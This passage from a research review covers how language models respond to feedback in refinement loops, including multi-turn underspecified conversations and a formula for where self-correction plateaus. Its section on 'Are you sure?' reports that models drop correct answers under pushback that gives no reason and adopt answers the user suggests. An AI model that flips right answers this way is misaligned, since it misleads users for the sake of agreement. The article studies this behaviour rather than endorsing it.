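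The experiment doesn't show that the strongest models no longer resist feedback. A message such as "remove 12 words" nearly contains the solution, whereas a model told which step of a proof is wrong still has to find a correct one. The experiment also tested only requirements that a program can check and didn't measure whether the revised text still read well.

### The same draft in different hands

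A model might do badly in a refinement loop only because its first drafts are worse. To test this, Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave different models the same starting drafts on 240 cases that required an exact length. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%.

The researchers also had Llama revise drafts from the other three models, and it did better with each model's drafts than with its own. Llama solved 84.6% of cases when it revised Qwen3 14B's drafts, while Qwen solved 15.8% of them. Llama led the other models by 42.5 to 77.1 points in all six comparisons, so the gap came mainly from revising. This suggests that the best model for writing a draft need not be the best at revising it, and a loop can use a different model for each.

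### Requested and actual changes

The final success rate doesn't show how a model responds to a single request. For exact-length tasks, one can compare the requested change with the actual one. Let $W(y_t)$ be the number of words in the draft after $t$ revisions and $N$ the target. The current error $d_t$, the requested change $c_t$ and the actual change $a_t$ are

$$d_t = W(y_t) - N, \qquad c_t = -d_t, \qquad a_t = W(y_{t+1}) - W(y_t)$$

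The next error is $d_{t+1} = d_t + a_t$. In the earlier 50-word example, the first draft had an error of 12, and the requested change was −12. The model cut 15 words, so the next error was −3. A model that always made the requested change would have $a_t = c_t$.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues measured these responses in ten open models. They kept each draft fixed and changed only the target and the matching feedback, asking for 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 words more or fewer. A model's response curve shows the median change it actually made for each change requested. They drew the curves from 24 texts and repeated the measurement on 48 others. The rank correlation between the two sets of curves was above 0.85 for every model.

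Gemma 2 9B kept fairly close to the requested change in length, whether shortening or lengthening a text. Qwen3 32B could cut too much when asked to shorten a text and add too little when asked to lengthen it. Qwen3 30B-A3B hardly responded to moderate requests, with a median change of zero for every request tested from 10 words fewer to 20 words more. On the second set of texts, it left the word count unchanged 59.5% of the time and moved closer to the target only 26.9% of the time.

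Such a model can waste every turn of a loop without obviously misunderstanding anything, because it may return a reworded text of exactly the same length. A check only for identical drafts would miss this, but comparing the requested change with the actual one would catch it after one or two turns.

A model with a good response curve can still fail often. Gemma's median edits were close to the requests, but it solved only 29.6% of the exact-length cases. The median can be close even when many edits overshoot or undershoot by a lot, and the loop succeeds only when a single draft has exactly the right length and all the required words.

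The curves also predict individual edits only roughly. In separate runs, predictions from each model's own curve missed the actual change by 15.5 words on average, compared with 17.5 for a single curve shared by all models. For six of the nine models tested, predicting no change was more accurate than using the model's own curve. The curves are therefore more useful for finding a model's blind spots than for forecasting its next draft. None of the ten models was a leading 2026 model, so GPT-5.6 Sol may not have these blind spots.

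### What training changes

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, changed the response curves differently for different models. Jiang, Liu and colleagues compared tuned and untuned versions and found that Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction 90.1% of the time after tuning, up from 30.7%. Qwen3 8B improved only from 39.1% to 47.4%. After tuning, Qwen3 8B's edits increased the error much less often (14.2% of the time, down from 47.3%), but it also left the word count unchanged more often.

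Training can also target revision directly. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) introduced SCoRe, an early success from Google DeepMind. When revising, the models got no outside feedback, only an instruction saying that there might be an error. Before training, revising this way lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on competition mathematics from 52.6% to 41.4%, because the model corrected wrong answers on 4.6% of the problems but replaced right answers with wrong ones on 15.8%.

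Training the model to imitate examples of successful corrections gained at most 1.8 points. Kumar and colleagues found two reasons. The model learned to correct the mistakes in the examples, which differed from the mistakes it made itself after training. It also tended to learn to give a good first answer and then change little or nothing, which was easier than learning to correct mistakes. In one version, adding examples in which a right answer stayed right stopped the model from spoiling right answers, but also stopped it from fixing wrong ones.

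SCoRe uses reinforcement learning to train a model on its own attempts, rewarding correct answers. The first stage rewards a correct second answer while keeping the first answer close to what the original model would write, so the model can't succeed just by improving its first answer. The second stage rewards both answers when correct and adds a bonus for improving from the first to the second. Revising lowered the original model's score by 11.2 points. After training, revising raised the score by about 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6 points.

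Reinforcement learning has a gap of its own. In a common form, the model answers each problem several times, a program marks the answers, and training favours the right ones over the wrong ones. If every answer is wrong, there is nothing to compare, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MulFeRL*, filled this gap with written feedback:

1. The model writes eight answers, and a program marks them. If at least one is right and one wrong, ordinary training goes ahead.
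2. If all eight are wrong, GPT-4o writes a short note that names the main problem and the steps to fix it. The model then writes eight new answers with the note in a fixed slot in its reasoning.
3. If some of the new answers are right, training compares them with the wrong ones beside them. If all eight are right, it compares them with the previous eight failures.
4. If all are still wrong, the model gets one more note. If that fails too, the problem has no effect on training.

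After training on 4,000 mathematics problems, Qwen3 4B averaged 68.4% on eight mathematics and science tests, up from 50.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 61.2%. The quality of the notes made a large difference. With notes from Qwen3 1.7B, the average was 61.3%, almost the same as with no notes. Notes from an untrained copy of the 4B model raised it to 65.6%.

These scores come from single answers without feedback, so they mainly show that the model became better at answering. Li and colleagues also tested several turns of GPT-4o feedback on one benchmark, and their model scored highest at every turn. But it also scored highest before any feedback, so this is only weak evidence that it had learned to use feedback better.

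### How much detail to return

Someone who is building a loop usually can't retrain the model, but can choose what the message contains. For the shop-bill program, four messages might describe the same fault:

- Pass or fail alone: "The test failed."
- The location of the error: "The fault is in the rounding on line 14."
- The size of the error: "The total is 3 cents too high."
- A proposed fix: "Add the exact prices and round once at the end."

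A bare rejection works best when the check is sound and the model has a fair chance of finding the answer in a few more tries. In three of Stechly and colleagues' four puzzle domains, adding detail to the rejection helped little. On harder questions, a bare rejection does much worse than detailed feedback, as the AIME results show. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), five models scored 1.1 to 7.4 points higher when they were told whether their first answer was right than when they had to judge it themselves. Some of this gain may have come from models leaving right answers unchanged. Models often kept a wrong answer they were confident about, even after being told it was wrong.

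The location of the error is the best-supported detail to include in feedback. In Blocksworld, naming only the first faulty step was enough to produce GPT-4's large gain, which makes sense because one early mistake in a plan can cause all the later ones. But when a draft has to meet separate requirements, the message should list every one it fails, because Lee and colleagues found that models made little progress on criteria missing from the prompt.

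The evidence on whether it helps to report the size of an error is indirect, because Jiang, Liu and colleagues always told the model how many words to add or remove and never tested the same loop without that number. The strongest models clearly could use it, and a program that already computes the number can report it with no extra work. Before building the loop with a weaker model, it is worth testing how the model responds to requests for changes of several sizes on a dozen drafts. If it ignores requests for small changes, another model can make the final adjustments.

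A proposed fix can be the most helpful kind of feedback, but a wrong one can do the most harm because a model that follows it will go in the wrong direction. In *Feedback Friction*, bad feedback accounted for more than a quarter of the lasting failures on some tasks, even though the feedback model could see the answer. A validator that can't see the answer will probably be wrong more often. Similarly, notes from a weak model gave almost no benefit in MulFeRL. A validator should therefore propose a fix only when there are good grounds for it, and otherwise report the fault and its location.

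The wording of the feedback matters too. Jiang, Liu and colleagues gave three models the feedback in three forms on the same 60 cases. Llama 3.1 8B solved 83.3% with the original wording, 76.7% with a concise version and 65.0% with a structured one. Neither alternative beat the original for any of the three models. The sample is small, but making feedback more concise or structured evidently doesn't always improve it.

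Weaker models have more to gain from good feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers. For example, they deleted the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only the inactive ones. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the answers without feedback and 95.6% with simulated user feedback. The much smaller Qwen3 8B improved from 42.7% to 77.9%.

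The same experiment shows that asking a model which revision is better can be a poor way to test feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had removed the planted error only when given feedback, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between the revisions made with and without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the repaired revision only 54.6% of the time. Anyone comparing two kinds of feedback message should therefore check directly whether each revision removed the error.

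## When the user gives the feedback

In most of the experiments so far, the validator had all the requirements from the start. People using a chatbot often state part of what they want, look at the result and add more, so a draft can fail a requirement they haven't mentioned yet. Their feedback may be as vague as "make it better", and sometimes they object to an answer that is right. Researchers have tested all three behaviors, mostly with simulated users, because real ones are slow and expensive.

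### Requirements that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared giving a model a task in one message with spreading it over several. They split instructions from existing tests into short pieces, which they call shards. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long it takes him to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives his rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages.

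GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had all the pieces of the task and revealed at most one per turn, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The tested model could ask questions, discuss the problem or answer it. The conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out, and Laban and colleagues counted only the best answer. Splitting the task therefore gave a model several attempts instead of the one it got with a single message.

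They tested 15 models on about 600 instructions from six tasks and ran each condition ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations. As a control, they also put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list. Scores with the list averaged 95.1% of those with the original instruction, so the rewording had lost little information. When the pieces arrived one at a time, scores fell by 39% on average, and every model lost at least a third. These are the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 100:

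| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to other software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| School arithmetic | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Table captions | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence German documents about equally well whether they received all the sentences at once or two per message. A model can translate each pair of sentences without the rest, whereas a new condition in a database query can change the whole query.

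Splitting an instruction across just two messages made GPT-4o's results less consistent. In a smaller test on 31 instructions, the gap between its better and worse runs grew from 19 points with one message to 49 with two. Laban and colleagues conclude that splitting the instruction into more pieces makes little further difference, but GPT-4o's gap kept growing, to 71 points with eight.

### Aptitude and unreliability

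To see what kind of failure this was, Laban and colleagues looked at how the scores $S$ varied across the ten runs of each instruction. They define aptitude $A$ as the score a model reaches in its best runs, and unreliability $U$ as the gap between its best and worst runs:

$$A = \text{percentile}_{90}(S), \qquad U = \text{percentile}_{90}(S) - \text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

Splitting the instructions across several messages lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%, leaving the best and worst runs of the same instruction about 50 points apart. Stronger models were more reliable when they received a single message, but all 15 models were about equally unreliable when the instructions were split.

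These measures are less separate than they sound, because four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail and every score on them is 0 or 100. An instruction that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it succeeds in only six, its aptitude is still 100, but its unreliability rises to 100. On these tasks, higher unreliability mostly means that instructions which used to succeed every time now succeed only some of the time. Most of the failed tasks were therefore within the model's ability, and another try had a fair chance of succeeding.

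### The same conversation in two versions

Suppose a teacher wants to know how much to charge each pupil for a museum trip. There are 40 pupils, the coach costs £600, the school pays half of the coach cost, and tickets cost £8 each. Each pupil therefore owes £7.50 for the coach and £8 for the ticket, a total of £15.50.

In the first version, the teacher reveals the requirements over five turns. The first message asks only for the price per pupil. The model could ask for the missing figures, but it assumes 30 pupils, a £480 coach, £12 tickets and a £5 packed lunch, and answers £33. The teacher's next message gives the number of pupils, and the price falls to £29. It rises to £32 when the teacher gives the cost of the coach, then falls to £28 with the ticket price and £20.50 with the school's contribution. The model has used every fact correctly, but the final price still includes the £5 lunch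 it assumed in the first turn.

In the second version, the first four turns are the same, but the fifth message restates everything: the price per pupil, the 40 pupils, the £600 coach, the £8 tickets and the school's half share. The model calculates the price from this list and gets £15.50. Restating the facts makes this answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the lunch is still in the earlier replies.

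Laban and colleagues print a real conversation that went wrong in much the same way. Llama 3.1 8B had to add up the calories in some pastries. Its first reply described four pastries unrelated to the question, and it later updated figures it had invented. By the end, it gave the calories for only one kind of muffin instead of the requested total.

Across the whole experiment, conversations with early answers tended to score lower. In the code and arithmetic tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first answered in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. All 15 models scored higher when they waited. However, the models chose when to answer, so part of the difference may be due to the problems, as those that lead a model to answer early may also be harder.

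Answers also got longer when the instruction arrived in pieces. Even fully correct programs were 27% longer on average, which suggests that parts of earlier drafts had stayed in. Models also made less use of the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations went to documents from that turn and only 8% to those from the second or third. The two reasoning models tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their replies were 33% longer on average, which left more room for assumptions.

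### Restating and starting again

Laban and colleagues tested two ways of repeating the requirements with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. In one, each message added a piece of the requirements and repeated all the earlier pieces. In the other, the pieces arrived one at a time and a final message restated them all, as in the teacher's second conversation. The table gives average scores on the four pass-or-fail tasks.

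| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with the earlier ones repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all restated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final restatement recovered about half of the loss. It contained the same facts as the single bulleted message but scored 14 to 18 points lower. The main difference is that the model's earlier replies were still in the prompt, so those replies seem to lower the score even after the user has stated everything clearly.

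This supports Laban and colleagues' advice to start a new conversation with all the requirements in one message. They suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said and pasting the result into the new chat. The user should read the summary before pasting it, because it could include an assumption such as the packed lunch. Automated loops can similarly remove old drafts by resetting the history.

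Simpler fixes did little for multi-turn conversations. A system prompt warning the model that the conversation would probably be underspecified and span several turns raised scores by about 1%. Setting the temperature to zero, which minimises variation, cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when the whole instruction came in one message. With split instructions, unreliability stayed at about 30 points even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero, because one different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

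### Newer models and the passive user

The study won an Outstanding Paper award at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The award committee acknowledged concerns that the tested models were dated but judged that the conclusions still applied (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026, *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*). Laban's team has since rerun the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

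A second repetition comes from critics of the original explanation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the models failed mainly because they misread what the user wanted. Assistants learn in training to be helpful, so when information is missing they answer for a typical user instead of refusing. The simulated user never objected to a wrong guess and just supplied the next fact, which a model can easily take as approval of its guess.

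They express the argument as a formula. Let $C$ be the conversation so far, $I$ a possible intention of the user and $R$ a response:

$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_I P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

The first factor is the model's ability to carry out a known intention, and the second is its ability to infer the intention. In the school trip example, suppose the model never makes an arithmetic error but assigns a 60% probability to the teacher wanting lunch included. It will then give the right price only 40% of the time, and better arithmetic won't help.

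The description of the simulated user is fair. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) used a similar simulation, and its prompt describes the user as "inherently lazy" and includes an instruction not to be proactive. A real teacher might well have asked where the lunch came from. But Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, because people change their minds, misunderstand terms and give up. The simulation could understate how well conversations go for some users and overstate it for others.

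Liu and colleagues' remedy is a mediator, a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant sees it. The mediator follows a short list of rules, such as using only figures the user supplied and ignoring the assistant's speculation. Another model derived the rules by comparing failed conversations with the full instructions behind them, using five examples from each task. The table gives average scores on the same four pass-or-fail tasks.

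| Model | Original instruction | One piece per message | With mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(Liu and colleagues print 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with the original instruction, but their four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss for each model. On GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary summary of the conversation reached only 54.7, and Mem0, which stores and retrieves facts about the user, reached 56.5, so forgetting was not the main problem. GPT-5.2 lost nearly half its score, a larger share than the much older GPT-4o-mini lost. This is hard to reconcile with the modest improvement that The Decoder reports. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, so its result may not hold for the newest ones.

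Liu and colleagues kept the passive user and changed what the assistant saw, so the mediator's success doesn't show that passive users caused the drop, or how much a user who objected would recover. They also claim that larger models and better training can't solve the problem because the conversation lacks the necessary information. That may be true in the early turns, but by the last turn the user has usually supplied every piece, and the bulleted list shows that these pieces are enough.

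Training seems to help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models to hold back their answers in the middle turns and, at the end, to answer as if they had received the full instruction at once. It concludes that this training can largely close the gap, although the test had only about 100 instructions per task.

The simplest version of the mediator is for users to copy their own messages into a new chat and leave out the model's replies. GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 in Laban and colleagues' test when all the pieces were in one message, and 73.9 in Liu and colleagues' test with the mediator. The two experiments differ in other ways, but there is no sign that the mediator works better once the user knows all the requirements. It is more useful while the user is still working them out.

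### Twelve rounds of "improve it"

Vague feedback is a different problem, because the user may have no further requirement in mind. Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025), in *Another Turn, Better Output?*, ran 12-turn conversations on 50 tasks in each of three areas (scientific ideas, data-science code and hard competition mathematics). The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

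In some conversations, the user made only vague requests ("improve it", "make it better" or "refine it"). In others, the user asked for something specific: more novelty or practicality for ideas, more speed or readability for code, and more detail on each step or an alternative method for mathematics.

After the first turn, the model saw only its last output and the request, not the original task. Few real users work this way. The experiment therefore tests how an output changes when the model revises it without the original task as a guide, and the results probably exaggerate the harm that vague feedback does in an ordinary chat.

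To measure how far an output had moved, Javaji and colleagues turned each one into a vector $V$ that represents its meaning. The drift at turn $t$ is

$$D_t = 1 - \frac{V(1)\cdot V(t)}{\|V(1)\|\,\|V(t)\|}$$

A drift of 0 means the vector still points in the same direction as the first one, and higher values mean the meaning has moved further away.

Ideas drifted furthest, with a final drift of 0.734 for Claude and 0.384 for Llama when the user asked for novelty. Most of the drift came early, and by the fifth turn each revision changed little. Llama's outputs still grew to more than 16 times their original length, but under 9% of the short phrases in its last outputs were new. Claude's grew to about four times their length, and 84% of the phrases were new. Asking for novelty made the early ideas more original, but feasibility fell as the turns went on. Asking for practicality brought Claude's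 ideas close to full marks for clarity and feasibility by the eighth turn.

Extra turns mostly made code worse. Claude and GPT-OSS passed the most tests on their first answer, with a 90% pass rate for Claude in one condition, and often fell to almost zero by the fourth turn. Much of this drop probably happened because the models no longer had the task instructions and so couldn't keep their programs compatible with them. Under vague requests, Claude's programs grew to over 40 times their original length. Code stayed readable when the user asked for readability, but requests for speed made it badly over-engineered. A judge model's rating of how well Claude's solutions suited the size of the problem fell from 9.34 to 2.44 out of 10 when the user asked for speed.

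Mathematics was the only field where late turns helped. Averaged over all the requests, Claude's accuracy rose from 32.4% to 45.2%, and Llama's from 6.9% to 40.5%. Most of the new correct solutions appeared between the eighth and twelfth turns. The wording of the request mattered a lot. Llama ended at about 82% accuracy when asked to elaborate on each step, 44% with "make it better", 34% with "improve it", and no more than 22% when asked for another method.

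The 82% is hard to believe. It puts a small 2024 model ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, which reached 76% with the same request, on problems chosen for their difficulty. A Gemini model marked the answers against the reference solutions, and it gave the soundness of Llama's reasoning an average of only 3.72 out of 10 in the last turn. Some of the answers marked correct may therefore have come from poor reasoning or generous marking. Javaji and colleagues didn't compare the 12 turns with 12 fresh attempts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from elaboration rather than from extra tries.

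The results for ideas and code still suggest that users should ask for a specific change if they have one in mind and otherwise keep the current draft, because a model told to improve something will usually change it whether or not it needs changing. With code, it is also worth saving the first version that works.

### "Are you sure?"

Users also challenge answers that are right. If the challenge gives no reason, the model learns only that the user has doubts. Ook Lee (not the Lee behind RefineBench) tested the effect of such challenges on four small open models in *Room to Reconsider* (2026). Each model answered a multiple-choice question, and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" whether the answer was right or wrong.

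Lee varied how much the model could write before giving a final answer. The questions came from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. All figures are percentages except those in the last column, which are percentage points.

| Model and test | Response limit (tokens) | First answers right | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
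|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 96 | 65.8 | 8.4 | 12.3 | −1.3 |
| Qwen3 4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 43.2 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 96 | 70.2 | 13.0 | 21.8 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 70.5 | 12.6 | 43.1 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARC | 1,024 | 85.9 | 3.6 | 49.6 | +3.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU | 1,024 | 59.0 | 19.7 | 33.7 | +2.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC | 1,024 | 76.6 | 12.8 | 36.8 | −1.2 |

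With room for a full response, the Qwen models gained more from the challenge than they lost. OLMo-2's changes were small enough to be due to chance. The extra room helped the models correct wrong answers but didn't generally help them keep right ones.

The challenge may explain little of the gains, because the models might have done as well if they had reasoned before their first answer. Lee took the first answer from the model's probabilities for the four letters, before it had written any reasoning, but the second came after as many as 1,024 tokens of reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues criticised earlier work on self-correction for this kind of unequal comparison.

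Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the first answer is right. Let $p$ be that share, $k$ the share of right answers that the model drops and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,c - p\,k$$

A challenge raises accuracy only when $p < c/(c+k)$, where $p$ is the model's initial accuracy, $c$ is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and $k$ is the share of right answers it drops. For Qwen3 4B on MMLU with full responses, the threshold is 76%, and the model started at 66%, so the challenge helped. OLMo-2 on ARC started at 76.6%, just above its threshold of 74.2%, so the challenge lowered its accuracy. The more accurate the first answers are, the more right answers the model can drop and the fewer errors it can correct. A model that is right 95% of the time and corrects half its errors loses accuracy if it drops more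 than about 2.6% of its right answers.

Models vary widely in how often they drop an answer under pushback. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback without a reason overturned 0.8% of eligible answers from Gemma 2 9B, 10.7% from Mistral 7B and 38.6% from Llama 3.1 8B. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that challenges without a reason led models to drop correct answers to factual questions but not to fix wrong ones. That differs from Lee's result, perhaps because a model that doesn't know a fact can't work it out by reasoning for longer.

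Models are less likely to abandon a correct answer when they are more certain of it, but they still sometimes do. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) sorted correct answers by how certain the model was. When asked "Are you sure?", the released models gave up more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. Versions without instruction tuning mostly kept their answers, but the tendency to give them up was already present after the first stage of that tuning, in which a model imitates example responses. Suggesting a specific answer in the user's second message had a stronger effect, and the released models adopted the suggestion 61% to 100% of the time.

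Attempts to reduce the problem have had little success. Lee told Qwen3 4B in its system prompt not to change an answer without a reason, but the share of right answers it dropped fell only from 7.9% to 7.3%. Lee also altered the model's internal activity to make it keep its answers. At one setting, the model stopped dropping right answers but also nearly stopped correcting wrong ones, so its accuracy stayed the same.

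Users can avoid some of the harm by changing what they ask. A specific objection, such as "the ticket price is £8, not £12", gives the model something to check. A user with only a vague doubt can ask the same question in a new chat, which gives a second answer without pressure to change the first. Ignoring an opening concession such as "You're right" also helps. OLMo-2 began about 80% of its replies with one but kept most of its correct answers.

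## Estimating where a loop will converge

A challenge such as "Are you sure?" raises accuracy if the model fixes more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. When a loop repeats such a step, the same two rates also predict the plateau, the success rate at which further rounds stop producing gains. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the formula and tested it. (The first author is not the Yang behind SWE-agent.)

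### Two rates and a plateau

Let $R$ be the retention rate, the probability that a right answer is still right after one more round. Let $C$ be the correction rate, the probability that a wrong answer becomes right. Yang and colleagues call them "confidence level" and "critique score". If $Acc_t$ is the share of right answers after $t$ rounds, then

$$Acc_t = R\,Acc_{t-1} + C\,(1 - Acc_{t-1})$$

The first term is the right answers that survive the round, and the second is the wrong answers that the round corrects. At the plateau $A^*$ the losses equal the gains, so $(1-R)A^* = C(1-A^*)$, which gives

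$$A^* = \frac{C}{1 - R + C}$$

Subtracting $A^*$ from both sides of the recurrence shows how fast the loop gets there. The distance to the plateau shrinks by the factor $R - C$ in every round:

$$Acc_t = A^* - (R - C)^t\,(A^* - Acc_0)$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, with $R = 0.95$ and $C = 0.20$. In the first round it spoils 3 of the 60 right answers and corrects 8 of the 40 wrong ones, which leaves 65 right. After the second round it has about 69. The plateau is $0.20/0.25 = 0.80$, because a model with 80 right answers loses 4 of them and gains 4 of the other 20. Each round multiplies the remaining gap to the plateau by 0.75, so the loop is still about 5 points short after five rounds and about 1 point short after ten.

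A model that starts with 90 right answers falls to the same plateau of 80%. In the first round it loses 4.5 right answers and gains 2 on average, so its accuracy drops to 87.5%, and after the second round it is about 86%. A better first draft doesn't raise the plateau, and a loop improves accuracy only if the first draft is below the plateau. The threshold for a useful challenge in Lee's "Are you sure?" experiment, $c/(c+k)$, is the same formula as the plateau's, with $k = 1 - R$.

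Even small losses matter because they recur in every round. In the example, raising the correction rate from 20% to 30% would lift the plateau from 80% to 86%, but cutting the loss of right answers from 5% to 1% would lift it to 95%. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* reports both rates for models that were told whether their answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions were right. One model corrected 37.2% of its wrong answers and kept 97.3% of its right ones. Another corrected only 16.8% but kept 99.9%. If those rates held in every round, the first model would plateau at 93% and the second at 99%. However, the second model started at 77.6% accuracy and would reach only about 91% after five rounds.

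### The test of the formula

Yang and colleagues used eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and eight datasets covering school arithmetic, code, instruction following and several kinds of question answering. They ran only some of the 64 possible pairings because of the cost. In each round, the model received the question and only its most recent answer. They estimated $R$ and $C$ from a single round, drew the predicted curve, and compared it with the actual accuracy over five rounds.

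The curves matched closely, and accuracy approached the predicted plateau without passing it. The researchers also set Llama 3 8B's starting accuracy to values from 0% to 100%, and it converged to the same level each time. With "Are you sure?" as the prompt, the model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell towards a plateau below its starting point, as the formula predicts when a prompt makes the model give up too many right answers. Yang and colleagues suggest measuring the rates for several prompts and choosing the one with the highest plateau.

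The test covered only self-correction without outside feedback, so it doesn't show that the formula works for a loop that returns compiler errors or a user's objections. All eight models also date from before 2025. The recurrence is arithmetic, so it holds for any model in any single round. But the assumption that the two rates stay constant from round to round, which Yang and colleagues checked directly on Llama 3 8B, may not carry over.

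In other studies, the rates changed from round to round. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compared open-ended answers with multiple choice. Accuracy generally levelled off after one or two rounds in both, but in open-ended answers the model spoiled right answers more often as revisions accumulated, so $R$ fell. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model kept improving through the third round, with correction rates of 68% and 61%, while a DeepSeek model stopped improving after the first, at 20%. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and only 22% of DeepSeek's.

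### Loops as control systems

Some researchers describe the same behaviour in terms of control theory, the study of devices such as thermostats that measure an output and adjust it. The system being controlled is called the plant, a sensor measures its error, and a controller decides how to adjust it. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) uses GPT-4 as the plant. The sensor combines the agreement among five sampled solutions, the model's stated confidence in each step, and a check that each step follows from the last. The controller then writes a repair instruction for the type of error found. Overshoot is a correction that makes the output worse, and oscillation is a return to the answer from two rounds before.

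The system restores the previous version when its error score rises by more than 0.1, and it stops when the score changes by less than 0.05. On 440 reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 58.4% without correction to 79.8% with the full system. When the system could not restore old versions, accuracy was 77.1%, and the share of tasks with an overshoot rose from 8.2% to 15.6%. The overshoot figures rely on the system's own error score, which can be wrong.

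Wu and colleagues also varied the maximum number of corrections. Accuracy was 73.4% with one, 78.2% with two, 79.8% with three and 79.6% with four. The first three gains are 15.0, 4.8 and 1.6 points, each about a third of the one before, as the recurrence predicts when $R - C$ is about one third.

Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, treat one model as both plant and controller. Their rule is to iterate only when $C/(1-R) > Acc/(1-Acc)$, which is equivalent to accuracy being below the plateau. Control theory therefore provides useful names here for the ways a loop can fail, but no new prediction.

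### Why a perfect validator may not lead to 100%

A validator that always recognises a right answer can stop the loop there, so no right answer is ever lost. Then $R = 1$ and the formula becomes

$$Acc_t = 1 - (1 - C)^t\,(1 - Acc_0)$$

For any $C$ above zero, accuracy rises towards 100%. Yang and colleagues simulated this case by using the known answers to stop Llama 3 8B as soon as it answered correctly, and report that the results followed the curve.

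The prediction fails if the wrong answers aren't equally fixable. Suppose 60 of 100 first answers are right. Of the 40 wrong ones, the model has a 40% chance of fixing each of 20 in any round and can never fix the other 20. The first round corrects 8 of the 40 on average, so the measured correction rate is 20%, exactly as if every wrong answer had a 20% chance. The two cases then separate:

| Round | Success if all wrong answers are equally fixable (%) | Success if half are never fixable (%) | Correction rate in that round, second case (%) |
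|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0 | 60.0 | – |
| 1 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 74.4 | 72.8 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 79.5 | 75.7 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 86.9 | 78.4 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 95.7 | 79.9 | 0.4 |

Success stops at 80%, even though the validator is perfect and the model never gets worse at the tasks it can do. The correction rate falls only because the fixable tasks leave the pool first. A one-round pilot can't show this.

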